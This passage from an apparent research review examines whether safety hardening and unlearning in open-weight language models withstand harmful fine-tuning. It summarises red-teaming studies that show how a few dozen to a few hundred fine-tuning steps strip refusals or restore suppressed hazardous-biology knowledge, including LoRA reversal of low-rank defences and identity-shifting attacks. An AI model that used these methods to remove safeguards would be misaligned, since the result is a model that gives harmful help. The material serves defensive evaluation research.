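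Within the bound, the adversary in LAT is stronger than the fine-tuner because it can choose a different δ for each prompt, whereas the fine-tuner has to find one ΔW that works for all of them. LAT should therefore give some protection against a sufficiently weak fine-tuning attack.

In the toy example, the step of size 1 lowers the score by 4.91. A jailbreak would have to shift h by 2.46 to do the same, well over the limit of 1. A step of size 0.4 lowers the score by 1.96, equivalent to a shift of 0.98, which is within the range the hardening protects against. But the attacker can take a second step from the new weights, which brings the equivalent shift to 1.87, and a third step makes the score negative.

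Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, based a defence on the ΔW·h argument. During safety training, their method adds the most damaging shift it can find to the output of each attention layer, with a limit ρ on the total size, and trains the model to give safe answers anyway. They tested it on Llama-2-7B in a fine-tuning service scenario, with 1,000 training examples that mixed SST2 with harmful data. They used a separate classifier to count the unsafe answers to 500 new instructions.

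| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers, ordinary safety training | Unsafe answers, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

The benefit shrinks as the share of harmful data rises, as one would expect if the shifts are outgrowing the bound. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 cut unsafe answers from 54.4% to 44.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on the user's own task from 94.4% to 89.0%. Nearly half the answers were unsafe after harmless fine-tuning alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that start with strong refusals.

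The explanation is also less certain than the algebra. Huang and colleagues measured how far activations on the safety data moved during fine-tuning, found that this drift increased with the share of unsafe answers, and conjectured that the drift caused those answers. Vaccine reduced both, which fits the conjecture, but a model that resists fine-tuning for some other reason might also show less drift. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, says only that drift "could be a plausible reason".

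### How fine-tuning exceeds the bound

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) makes a stronger claim for the same kind of training, describing the region around a model's activations as "exactly the neighborhood that a later harmful fine-tuning step would explore". This is true of a small enough step, but an attacker with the weights can take more steps or larger ones, and the limit ρ applies only to the adversary that the developer simulated. The paper's defence adds a second component that simulates a harmful update to the weights.

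The simplest way for fine-tuning to exceed the bound is to make larger changes, but it also acts in more places than the adversary did in training. Sheshadri and colleagues let their adversary alter four layers, and only at the positions of the prompt. Full fine-tuning changes every layer, and each changed layer affects every token, including those the model generates in its answer. A small shift in one layer carries into the next, where another ΔW adds to it. Even if each shift stays within its layer's limit, together they can produce a combination that never occurred in adversarial training.

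The attacker also adapts to the defence. Each gradient passes through the hardened network, so the update changes whichever weights most easily restore compliance, including any that the hardening has just altered. The adversary used in hardening searches only briefly. When O'Brien and colleagues combined LAT with RR, theirs took four optimisation steps per training step, whereas a fine-tuner can take hundreds.

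Comparisons of attack strength are consistent with this explanation. Hossain and colleagues found that perturbing embeddings made models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only mildly more harmful, while full and LoRA fine-tuning produced average StrongREJECT scores of 0.82 and 0.81 across the models they tested.

Representation rerouting (RR) doesn't train against a simulated adversary, so it has no perturbation bound ε and the ΔW·h argument gives it no guarantee. Zou and colleagues called RR "attack-agnostic", but their reasoning assumed fixed weights. A fine-tuner can change which representation leads to a harmful answer, or how later layers respond to the rerouted representation.

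RR's change to the weights may also be quick to undo because it is low-rank. If RR adds a correction BA to the original weights, then adding −BA, which has the same rank, restores the original model exactly. An attacker who uses LoRA of that rank on the same layers could therefore reverse the change completely. This doesn't establish how many steps gradient descent would need to find that reversal or an equally effective change.

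*HARC* (2026) offers some evidence that a defence withstands fine-tuning longer when it changes more of the model's activations. The HARC defence alters only a small set of directions in the activations, to preserve the model's other behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned hardened versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples, HARC's protection was gone after about 160 examples, no better than ordinary safety training, while RR lasted until about 400. They suggest that RR lasts longer because it moves the whole activation vector at two layers, which leaves the attacker more to undo. This explanation is reasonable, but RR and HARC also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the breadth of the change is responsible. A third defence, whose training loss covers every layer, also seemed to resist fine-tuning, but it refused so many harmless requests that its apparent resistance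 is hard to trust.

### The wrapper account

The arguments so far, which concern distance and direction in weight space, don't show whether the attacker rebuilds an ability the model had lost or uncovers one it still had.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves abilities from pretraining in place. If a network learned a computation f in pretraining, fine-tuning appears to turn it into g∘f, where g is a small, localised transformation of f's output that they call a wrapper. Deleting a few parts of the network or training it further should then remove g and restore f.

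To test this, they needed models whose abilities they knew in advance, so they trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar. In one experiment, they first trained a model to count the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b on strings that contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get the right answer by counting b, or by counting a as before (f) and adding one (g).

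Models with little pretraining on counting b used the shortcut, so they did well on strings with the fixed difference and badly on others. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, pruning just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and damaged performance on the new task. Simple classifiers could also recover the number of a's from the model's inner layers, even though the model no longer output it.

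Retraining took longer than the "only a few gradient steps" described in the paper's summary. Models that had practised counting b in pretraining recovered the old task in 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had used the shortcut needed about 3,000. A control that had never learned to count a needed 4,500. The shortcut models were therefore faster than the control, but by less than one would expect if only a thin layer blocked the old ability.

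In another test, Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them in several ways to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. They compared the six fine-tuned models with a control that had never seen a twist in pretraining. Two of the six started level with the control, with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, these two wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control, which had caught up by 3,000 steps. The other four models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before retraining began, so their rapid relearning is weaker evidence of a hidden ability. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from a small number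 of stories.

These experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning produces wrappers in small models. At a higher learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining rate instead of a hundredth, some fine-tuned models also lost part of the original computation. How much fine-tuning changes that computation therefore depends on how hard one trains, and the results don't rule out a method that removes an ability altogether. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the wrapper account as a reason for LAT. It is an inference that hardened chat models also have wrappers, and one can test it by comparing how quickly they regain the suppressed behaviour with how quickly a model that never had it learns it. By contrast, when O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology texts from pretraining so that models never learned the material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it.

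### Safety training as a direction in weight space

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked for something like a wrapper in refusal training itself. They again used small models and an artificial language, in which each instruction combined a task with an object and only some combinations counted as unsafe. Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe instructions with a single null token, which stood in for a refusal.

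Subtracting the weights before safety training from those after it gives a matrix ΔW. In the layers they examined, ΔW had a strong effect on activations from unsafe instructions and almost none on those from safe ones. Successful jailbreaks produced activations that resembled safe instructions, so they largely escaped the effect of ΔW. The researchers then set the weights to

W(α) = W_before + α·ΔW

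and varied α. Raising it from 0 to 1 mainly changed the response to unsafe instructions. Raising it above 1 made a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe ones.

This closely resembles doubling w in the toy example. Moving further along ΔW makes the model more resistant to jailbreaks, but someone who can edit the weights can still move back along the same line to W_before. In the same experiments, safety training made the model's output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs. That sensitivity is a gradient with respect to the input, like the slope w in the toy example, so we can't infer the gradient with respect to the weights from it.

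The researchers repeated several of their analyses on Llama 2 and Llama 3 with similar results. For these models, they compared the pretrained version with the chat version, so the difference in weights reflects instruction tuning as well as safety training. The finding of a line in weight space also comes from ordinary refusal training, so it is still a conjecture that LAT or RR produces an equally simple ΔW.

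### Different attacks break different stages

*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that two fine-tuning attacks with nearly the same result work in different ways, so reinforcing a single safety mechanism might not stop both. Both attacks used ten examples and five gradient steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The explicit attack trained the model on harmful requests with compliant answers. The identity-shifting attack trained it to adopt a new identity and introduce itself at the start of its answers. Both raised average harmfulness from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

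The researchers divided a refusal into three steps: recognising the request as harmful, beginning with words such as "Sorry", and completing the refusal without unsafe content. To test recognition, they computed a direction from average activations, much as ReFAT does, and checked at each layer how well it separated new harmful requests from harmless ones. To test the opening, they compared logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. To test completion, they gave the attacked model the first words of a refusal and let it continue.

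| Stage | Explicit attack | Identity-shifting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Clear signal from about layer 14, sharp decline after layer 19 | Signal about as clear as in the original model |
| Beginning a refusal | Logits of common refusal openings fall by 7.0 on average | Logits of common refusal openings fall by 3.9 on average |
| Completing a refusal | Often turns unsafe | Turns unsafe more often |

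Even when the researchers supplied up to 50 tokens of refusal, the attacked models still produced unsafe answers about half as often as they did without it. Restoring the original first few words is therefore not enough to repair the models.

In both attacks, the middle layers still carried a signal that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Much of the change happened higher up, where attention layers and the final layer pushed the model towards openings such as "Here". This fits the wrapper account, because the attacker didn't need to erase the model's recognition of harm. But the explicit attack also disturbed the signal in the upper layers, so the damage isn't confined to the choice of opening words. The signal there may have moved to a different direction rather than weakened, because the researchers measured it in the attacked model along a direction computed on the original.

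The identity-shifting attack may get around hardening methods that rely on a particular direction. It moved activations by similar amounts on harmful and harmless requests, and Leong and colleagues concluded that the shift was at right angles to the direction of harmfulness. ReFAT simulates removing a direction very similar to that one, but this attack works quite differently. RR leaves Llama 3's layers above 20 unchanged, and an attacker could alter how those layers respond. Both weaknesses are predictions based on one ordinary 32-layer chat model. Leong and colleagues did not attack a hardened model, whose refusals may depend on different parts of the network.

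## Tests of hardened chat models under harmful fine-tuning

Two research groups fine-tuned jailbreak-hardened models on harmful examples, and both broke every hardened model they tried. Che and colleagues used at most 64 examples and 16 gradient steps. Hossain and colleagues used 1,350 examples and up to 1,024 steps, and searched for the most damaging settings for each model. After an attack in this larger test, models hardened by RR, LAT, ReFAT or CRL and the ordinary chat model they came from all refused only about one harmful request in ten.

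### Small attacks on nine versions of Llama 3

Che and colleagues ran their jailbreaking experiment on nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Version | Extra training |
|---|---|
| Original | None beyond Meta's own |
| Two community models | More refusal training |
| DeRTa | Refusal training that covers answers which have already begun to comply |
| RR | Representation rerouting |
| LAT control | Refusal training without a latent adversary |
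| LAT | Refusal training with a latent adversary |
| TAR | Refusal training against simulated fine-tuning attacks |
| Lexi-Uncensored | Fine-tuning to comply with every request |

The researchers tried eleven attacks on these models. Five changed the prompt: GCG, a similar token search called AutoPrompt, a search that favours natural-looking text, a version of PAIR, and a handwritten prompt. Two perturbed the embeddings or the activations, and another deleted the 15% of weights with the lowest importance scores. The last three were fine-tuning attacks: LoRA on harmless data, LoRA on harmful data, and full fine-tuning on harmful data. The researchers also used Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs.

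Che and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, taken from held-out examples in the dataset of Sheshadri and colleagues. If anything, this should have favoured the LAT model, which had learned to refuse requests of the same kind. Full fine-tuning ran for 2 or 8 steps and LoRA for 4 to 16. A fine-tuning attack therefore needed at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes, whereas GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes.

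For each attack, Che and colleagues measured how much the StrongREJECT score rose above the model's score on plain harmful requests. They jailbroke every safety-tuned model, and fine-tuning and Cascade were the most effective attacks. On eight of the nine models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the score at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The exception was the uncensored model, which complies without any attack, so fine-tuning could add little.

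The result for RR is the most informative because Zou and colleagues had claimed that RR removes a model's ability to produce harmful output. The RR model is meant to answer harmful requests with incoherent text, so an attacker who wants a high StrongREJECT score has to restore coherent harmful answers, not just suppress refusals. If a few dozen examples can do that, the model must have kept most of that ability through the hardening.

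The comparison between fine-tuning and prompting is less certain. Che and colleagues required each attack to be universal, meaning that one string or one perturbation had to work on every request. This was to ensure that attacks drew out a general capability rather than forcing one particular answer. GCG and PAIR normally tailor a prompt to each request, so the rule probably weakened them, whereas fine-tuning is universal by nature. The finding that fine-tuning breaks hardened models doesn't depend on this comparison.

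Attacks this short show that a few fine-tuning steps are enough to break a hardened model. They are less suited to detecting partial protection, such as a hardened model that withstands twice as many steps as the original. To measure that, a tester would need to run attacks of increasing length and set a fixed level of harmfulness at which a model counts as broken.

Later work has described these results more favourably. O'Brien and colleagues cite Che and colleagues for the claim that circuit breaking is the state of the art in tamper resistance. Che and colleagues did place RR first in one ranking, but they were ranking unlearning methods, and they scored each method before any attack, on how much biology knowledge it removed and how much general ability it preserved. After the strongest tampering attack, several other methods kept more of the knowledge suppressed than RR did. The ranking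 is therefore no evidence that a chat model hardened with RR keeps refusing after fine-tuning.

### Searching for the most damaging settings

An attacker who fails with one learning rate can try another. A tester who runs only one fixed attack may therefore conclude that a defence works when the attack failed because its settings were poor. This matters most for hardened models, since settings chosen on an ordinary model may be wrong for one whose activations have changed.

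Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a test bed that repeats each attack with many settings. They applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made with RR, LAT, ReFAT, CRL and TAR. For these they used the weights published by each method's developers, so a poor result can't be due to a faulty reimplementation.

| Attack | Training data | What the attacker changes |
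|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning (full and LoRA) | 1,350 harmful requests with compliant answers | Weights |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | The same examples in French | Weights |
| Jailbreak-tuning (three variants) | Harmful examples with a fixed jailbreak framing added | Weights, through LoRA |
| Benign fine-tuning (full and LoRA) | 1,350 passages from books | Weights |
| Embedding attack | None | Artificial token embeddings added to the prompt |

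The researchers ran 40 trials of each of the eight fine-tuning attacks on each of the 21 models, for a total of 6,720 fine-tuning runs. Each trial used a different combination of learning rate, number of steps, prompt format and, where relevant, LoRA rank. The learning rates spanned a factor of 1,000, and a search algorithm chose each new combination based on the results of previous trials. The embedding attack used seven to eight times as much compute per run, so they tested only one configuration, which earlier work had found effective.

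After each of the 40 trials per model and attack, they measured the StrongREJECT score and the accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. They discarded every trial in which accuracy had fallen by more than 10% of its starting value, for example from 40% to below 36%. From the remaining trials, they reported the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, which is the worst outcome that left the model roughly as capable as before.

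### Results for the defended models

Every model, including all five defended ones, scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack. A refusal scores 0 and no response scores above 1, so an average above 0.74 means the model refused fewer than 26% of the requests. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack.

CRL had an average score of 0.85 across the malicious attacks, the same as the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates after tampering were also similar. The CRL, ReFAT, RR and LAT models refused about 9% to 13% of harmful requests, and the undefended model refused 10%.

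If the undefended model's score and refusal rate cover the same responses, the 90% of responses that were not refusals must have averaged about 0.85 / 0.90 = 0.94, so nearly all of these harmful answers were specific and convincing by the grader's standards.

CRL does protect against prompt attacks. When Hossain and colleagues applied their own implementation to the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of GCG, a strong prompt attack, fell from 15% to 5%. Yet CRL in its published form gave no measurable protection against a determined fine-tuner.

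TAR was the exception among the five, with a refusal rate of 38% after tampering. TAR trains against simulated tampering, so this isn't an example of protection carrying over from jailbreak training. The TAR model was also much less capable than the others before any attack, which complicates the comparison.

Some of the people who ran these tests had also developed the defences. Samuel Simko, the first author of the CRL paper, co-wrote TamperBench, and Stephen Casper co-wrote both tests and the two LAT papers. The tests are therefore not fully independent of the defences, but this probably makes the negative results more credible, since the researchers had no obvious reason to want their own defences to fail.

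### Benign fine-tuning

CRL's one clear advantage was against accidental damage. After benign fine-tuning on passages from books, its average StrongREJECT score was 0.26, about a quarter lower than the undefended model's 0.35.

The difference matters to a developer whose customers fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes, without wanting to remove its refusals. But it may overstate how well CRL withstands fine-tuning. A hardened model can start with a lower score than the original, so some of the difference may have existed before training began. Comparing how much each score rose would isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

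Both figures also come from the most harmful of the 40 settings within the utility limit. A customer who picks sensible settings once would probably do less damage.

The pattern fits the idea that hardening can withstand small shifts in the activations, although CRL's training doesn't guarantee this. The result for one checkpoint also doesn't show that RR or LAT would do equally well.

### How the strength of the attack changes the verdict

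An earlier version of the TamperBench paper reported that CRL was considerably resistant. Its LoRA attack used 64 harmful examples, as Che and colleagues had. Its jailbreak-tuning attack used 5,000 examples, 100 of them (2%) harmful, which simulates an attack by a customer who has to get past a provider's data filter. For the revised version, which assumes open weights, Hossain and colleagues used 1,350 examples, all harmful, and allowed longer training.

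| Average score after malicious attacks | Undefended | CRL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Revised version, rubric grader | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Revised version, fine-tuned grader | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

Most or all of CRL's apparent resistance disappeared under the stronger attacks. Even in the earlier version, its highest score across all attacks was only 0.01 below the undefended model's, so at least one of the weaker attacks had already succeeded almost completely. The average made CRL look more resistant because it included attacks that worked badly, even though an attacker needs only one effective attack.

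The two versions differ in several ways, so the number of harmful examples may not explain the whole change. Hossain and colleagues varied that number more directly in a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, running 70 trials of a LoRA attack with 64 harmful examples and 70 with 3,000. The best scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Allowing two other optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates, did not improve the scores. More data therefore helps the attacker, though the gain on this undefended model was moderate.

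According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps.

RR may still partially resist attacks that use fewer examples than TamperBench allowed. In the HARC experiments, it outlasted ordinary safety training and gave way only after about 400 harmful examples. TamperBench could easily miss a delay of that size, because its attackers had 1,350 examples from the start. The HARC figure is harder to reconcile with the results of Che and colleagues, who jailbroke the RR model with at most 64 examples. The two groups used different settings and measures of failure, and a count of examples means little without the learning rate and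 the number of passes through the data. RR may well make an attack harder, but probably not hard enough to stop an attacker willing to collect a few hundred examples.

### The utility limit

The limit on lost accuracy excludes attacks that leave a model compliant but useless. Without the limit, Hossain and colleagues found that such attacks are common. For example, the most harmful setting for full fine-tuning on harmful data then lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by about 41 percentage points. In the earlier version, the same kind of attack cut the ReFAT model's accuracy from 40% to zero. The resulting models still scored high on StrongREJECT, even though they were unlikely to be of practical help to anyone.

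StrongREJECT scores gibberish as harmless. It can also give a high score to a damaged model that answers fluently and confidently, because a wrong answer can still be specific and convincing.

The choice of a 10% limit on accuracy loss also affects how defences compare. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit to 20% in the earlier version, CRL was one of four models whose scores rose by at least 10 points. CRL had seemed more resistant partly because the 10% limit narrowly excluded some successful attacks. These attacks are realistic, since an attacker might accept a 15% loss of accuracy on exam questions if the model then answered everything.

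The limit is very strict for a model that starts with a low score. TAR scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the other defended models scored at least 40%. A tenth of TAR's score is 1.8 points, so it can lose only about 10 of the 560 questions, compared with about 22 for a model that starts at 40%. The sampling error on TAR's score is about 1.6 points, so chance can easily determine whether an attack on it counts.

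TAR's low accuracy is partly due to the format of its answers. In 22% of its responses, it did not give the letter of an answer, often writing out the text of an option instead, and the automatic marking counted these responses as wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model mark the responses, TAR's accuracy rose to 24%. The remaining gap of at least 16 points suggests a real loss of ability. For the other models, the two ways of marking agreed in 98.4% of cases.

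The search may understate what an attacker can achieve. The algorithm optimized only for the StrongREJECT score, and the researchers applied the accuracy limit after all 40 trials had finished. If many trials explored settings that ruined the model, few would have tested settings near the best usable one. An attacker could optimize for both the score and accuracy during the search.

MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for general ability, but a poor one for some specialised skills. Hossain and colleagues compared it with other tests in 28 cases where tampering had lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%. Scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of those cases. Scores on LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research, showed no such relation. A developer worried about biological misuse would therefore need to measure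 those skills separately, because whether an attack stays within the MMLU-Pro limit may not show whether it damaged them.

### Graders and incoherent answers

Hossain and colleagues scored the same responses with two versions of StrongREJECT. In one, GPT-4o-mini applied the written rubric. The other used a smaller model, fine-tuned to predict the rubric's overall score, that testers can run on their own machines.

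The two graders supported the same main findings but gave different scores. Switching from the rubric grader to the fine-tuned one lowered the undefended model's average from 0.85 to 0.76 and CRL's from 0.85 to 0.70, so the choice of grader affected CRL's score more than the defence did. A paper that took its baseline from the rubric grader and its defended score from the fine-tuned one could report a reduction of 0.15, even though the rubric grader alone shows none.

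For CRL, the rubric result deserves somewhat more weight, because the fine-tuned grader was trained to imitate rubric-based scores and can add its own errors. Neither result shows a large benefit from CRL. The choice of grader matters less for TAR, which scored 0.41 with the fine-tuned grader, far below the undefended model's 0.76.

Refusal rates help to separate unwillingness from incompetence, but an incoherent answer doesn't count as a refusal. A low refusal rate for the RR model could therefore mean that it complied or that it still produced nonsense. For at least one attack, the StrongREJECT score was above 0.74, which would be impossible if most answers were nonsense. Some other attacks on RR may have removed its refusals without restoring useful answers.

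Hossain and colleagues read ten responses from each of several models, before and after a LoRA attack, to see how often incoherence occurs. Before the attack, the post-trained Qwen3-4B refused five requests and answered the other five incoherently. An automatic score would have made all ten look safe. After the attack, it refused two and gave one incoherent answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused three requests before the attack and replied directly to all ten afterwards. These samples are tiny, none of the models had been hardened, and a direct reply isn't necessarily harmful. Still, they suggest that testers should read some of the output before crediting a low score to a defence.

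### One base model and a few checkpoints

All the hardened models in the two main tests are based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. Hossain and colleagues extended their attacks to models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but those models had no added defences, so their results provide little evidence about whether hardening lasts longer in a larger model.

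A defence might protect a larger model better or worse than a smaller one. A larger model has more capacity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so a defence might change it more thoroughly without making it less useful. But a larger model also tends to learn from fewer examples, which helps the attacker as well.

Results from hardening one model family might not generalise to another, since ordinary post-training had opposite effects in two families of undefended models. In the Qwen3 family, models with instruction and safety training scored lower after tampering than the base models they came from, while in the Llama 3 family they scored higher. With the fine-tuned grader, for instance, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models averaged 0.62 with such training and 0.75 without it, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama models averaged 0.78 with it and 0.70 without it. Hossain and colleagues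 attribute the Llama result mainly to the instruction-tuned models' better answers, since the two kinds of Llama model refused about equally often.

Both tests also relied on a small number of published checkpoints. Each reflects one set of training choices, usually tuned to block prompts while keeping the model useful. Longer or more aggressive RR or LAT training might produce protection that withstands more fine-tuning, though the model would also refuse more harmless requests. Most of the developers had no reason to look for such settings, because they were not trying to stop an attacker who could change the weights.

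## Suppressed knowledge and how fast fine-tuning brings it back

RR and LAT can also suppress what a model knows. The developer trains the model on texts about a dangerous subject, usually biology, instead of on harmful requests. Ideally, the model then scores no better than chance on a test such as WMDP-Bio. Most reports that these methods partly withstand fine-tuning come from such experiments.

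Recovery is easier to measure for knowledge than for refusals, because a test score has a known floor (guessing) and a known ceiling (the original model). Let S₀ be the original model's score, S₁ the score after suppression and S₂ the score after an attack. The attack has then recovered this share of what the model lost:

R = (S₂ − S₁) / (S₀ − S₁)

A high R doesn't prove that the model still had the knowledge, because attackers often fine-tune on biology papers, which may teach the subject again. One check is to fine-tune on text that doesn't contain the missing facts.

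### Eight ways to make a model forget biology

Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods, each on 1,600 passages of hazardous biology and up to 1,600 passages of ordinary encyclopaedia text. They saved eight checkpoints per method and chose one by its unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) / (0.70 − 0.25)

The denominator is the original model's score minus the score expected from guessing. General ability is a weighted average of two multiple-choice tests and MT-Bench, which tests long written answers and counts for half. RR lowered WMDP-Bio by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, so its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96, the highest of the eight.

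The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the chosen checkpoints. The last column is R, calculated from the rounded scores.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | not applicable |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% |
| RMU (pushes activations towards a random vector) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% |
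| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% |
| RepNoise (makes activations resemble noise) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 88% |
| ELM (imitates a model ignorant of the subject) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 102% |
| GradDiff (makes the biology texts less likely) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% |
| PB&J (projects activations) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 85% |
| TAR (trains against simulated tampering) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% |

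Zou and colleagues developed RR from RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a method by Li and colleagues. RR held up much better than RMU against prompt attacks but worse against tampering. The best prompt attack raised the RR model's score by only 0.02, so a developer who tested only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised the score by 0.40.

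TAR kept its score low, but mostly because training had badly damaged the model. The trained model scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original, and often struggled to write fluent text.

Che and colleagues trained RR, ELM and GradDiff as LoRA adapters and the other five methods by changing the model's own weights. The three LoRA methods had the highest scores after tampering, at 0.66 to 0.71, as expected if low-rank changes are easier to reverse. The LoRA attacks also used rank 16, the same as RR's adapter. But the methods differ in much more than rank, and RepNoise, which changed the model's own weights, did hardly better than RR, at 0.65.

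### The budget behind the scores

Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning stayed within 16 steps and 128 examples, but their appendix lists several runs on 400 passages, most of them for 50 steps. One is listed at 25 steps, but its two passes through 400 passages in batches of 16 would also take 50. RR's recovery is therefore evidence that 50 steps are enough, but not necessarily 16. Either amount is tiny compared with the training in which the model learned biology.

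The shortest run gives better evidence of whether the knowledge was still there. It took a single gradient step on 64 passages of at most 512 tokens each, from a collection of biology papers chosen to be non-hazardous. This raised WMDP-Bio scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The exceptions were TAR and one of the other seven methods, which include RR. About 30,000 tokens of harmless biology can't have taught the models the answers to a test on dangerous biology.

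Some of the rise may reflect test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option on WMDP-Bio scores 0.46. A model that scores 0.26 isn't using that strategy, and fine-tuning might restore it before restoring any knowledge of biology. RR's score of 0.66 and RMU's of 0.57 are too high for this to be the whole explanation, but a rise from 0.26 to 0.45 would be weak evidence that knowledge had returned.

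### Relearning from two passages

LAT did better in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, who used a much smaller attack. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge using two methods, RMU and gradient ascent (GA), each with and without LAT. GA lowers the probability the model assigns to the hazardous texts. For the attack, they fine-tuned the model for 20 steps on the same two passages, drawn at random from those texts. They tested the model after 5, 10 and 20 steps, kept the highest score, and repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

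On average, the attack recovered 74.7% of the lost score without LAT and 59.9% with it. Two passages can't contain the answers to a test of about a thousand questions, so most of what came back must have been in the model already, with or without LAT.

The gain from LAT is also less clear than the averages suggest.

| Method and test | Original model | Before the attack | After the attack | Rise | Share recovered |
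|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, biology | 0.625 | 0.374 | 0.630 | 0.256 | 102% |
| GA with LAT, biology | 0.625 | 0.269 | 0.554 | 0.285 | 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 0.432 | 0.284 | 0.350 | 0.066 | 45% |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 0.432 | 0.244 | 0.310 | 0.066 | 35% |

In the cybersecurity test, the two RMU models gained exactly the same amount. The share recovered, R, is lower with LAT only because that model started lower, which makes the denominator larger. LAT had suppressed more knowledge but didn't slow its return. The GA models are harder to compare because the one without LAT had already reached the original model's score and had little left to regain. The one with LAT hadn't reached that score after 20 steps, which may be a sign of real resistance.

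With only three seeds, the difference between RMU and RMU with LAT could also be due to chance. After relearning biology, RMU scored 0.503 with a standard error of 0.058, and RMU with LAT scored 0.430 with a standard error of 0.074. The difference is 0.073, which is smaller than its standard error of about 0.094.

Che and colleagues found the opposite order, with RMU at 0.57 after tampering and RMU with LAT at 0.64. Several things could explain this. Their LAT model had forgotten less, scoring 0.32 before tampering against 0.26 for plain RMU. Their attacker had up to 400 passages, while Sheshadri and colleagues allowed two. They also reported the most successful of many attacks on one checkpoint, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues averaged one fixed attack over three training runs. An average over weak attacks can exaggerate a defence's advantage, as it did for CRL in the tests of refusal.

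### Models that never learned the material

To find out how much of the recovery is new learning, researchers need a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed documents that contained at least two of 6,178 terms typical of hazardous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They also applied RR, alone and with LAT, to a model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered and suppressed models therefore had the same architecture and amount of pretraining, but differed in whether they had been trained on much text about hazardous biology.

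The researchers showed three other language models the WMDP-Bio answer options without the questions and discarded the 405 questions that all three still got right, which left 868. In a second version of the test, they hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability, adjusting for answer length.

The attack was also far larger than the ones above. It made two passes through 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues list took 3,000 steps. They ran their own attack four times on each model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA, and averaged the results.

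The filtered models resisted the attack for its full length, more than ten times as long as the models with RR, with or without LAT. Relearning was therefore much faster than learning from scratch with the same texts and settings. This comparison tests the wrapper account, and it indicates that RR had hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

Fine-tuning on harmless text also suggests that RR and RR with LAT suppress knowledge without removing it. When the researchers replaced the biology papers with Wikipedia articles, both methods quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Wikipedia is an unlikely source for the specialised virology in the test, and if it had supplied the answers, the filtered models should have improved too.

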